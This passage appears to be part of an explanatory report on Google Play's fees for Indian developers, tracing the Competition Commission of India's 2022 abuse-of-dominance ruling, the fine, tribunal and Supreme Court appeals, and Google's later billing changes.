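Developers' earnings also depend on Google's fees. Play has generally charged 15 or 30% on sales of digital goods, and for years Google required developers to use its billing system for those sales. In October 2022 the Competition Commission of India found that Google had abused its dominant position through these rules and by promoting its payment app, Google Pay. Inc42's *Google Vs CCI* reports that the Commission fined Google ₹936.44 crore. The fine was more than Indian publishers earned from overseas customers through Play in 2025.

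Google then let Indian developers offer another payment system and reduced its fee by 4 percentage points for those sales. For a ₹100 purchase, a developer on the lower 15% rate would pay Google ₹11 instead of ₹15, but would also pay another company perhaps ₹2 to process the payment. Many developers objected that this saved them very little. In March 2024 Google removed apps belonging to several Indian companies that had not paid its fees, including the matchmaking service Bharat Matrimony and the job site Naukri. It restored them within days, after the government intervened.

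An appeals tribunal agreed in March 2025 that Google's billing policy was unfair, but cut the fine to about ₹220 crore, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Billing Policy Anti-Competitive, India Court Rules* (2025). In May the tribunal corrected what it called an "inadvertent error" and restored two of the Commission's orders, Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench. One requires Google to disclose its data policies, and the other bars it from using billing data to gain a competitive advantage. The second order matters to startups because Google, which also makes apps, could use billing records to see which apps are making money.

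Google, the Commission and the Alliance of Digital India Foundation, which represents startups, appealed. Storyboard18's *Google, CCI, ADIF lock horns in Supreme Court* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the appeals, and Informist's *SC admits CCI, Google's appeal against NCLAT order* (2025) reported that the court planned a hearing for November 2025. The court does not appear to have given a final ruling by early December 2026.

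Google (2026) announced that it would give developers more choice of billing systems and charge separately for using Play and for processing payments. A developer who uses another payment company could avoid Google's processing charge, though the saving would depend on how much Google charged for using Play.
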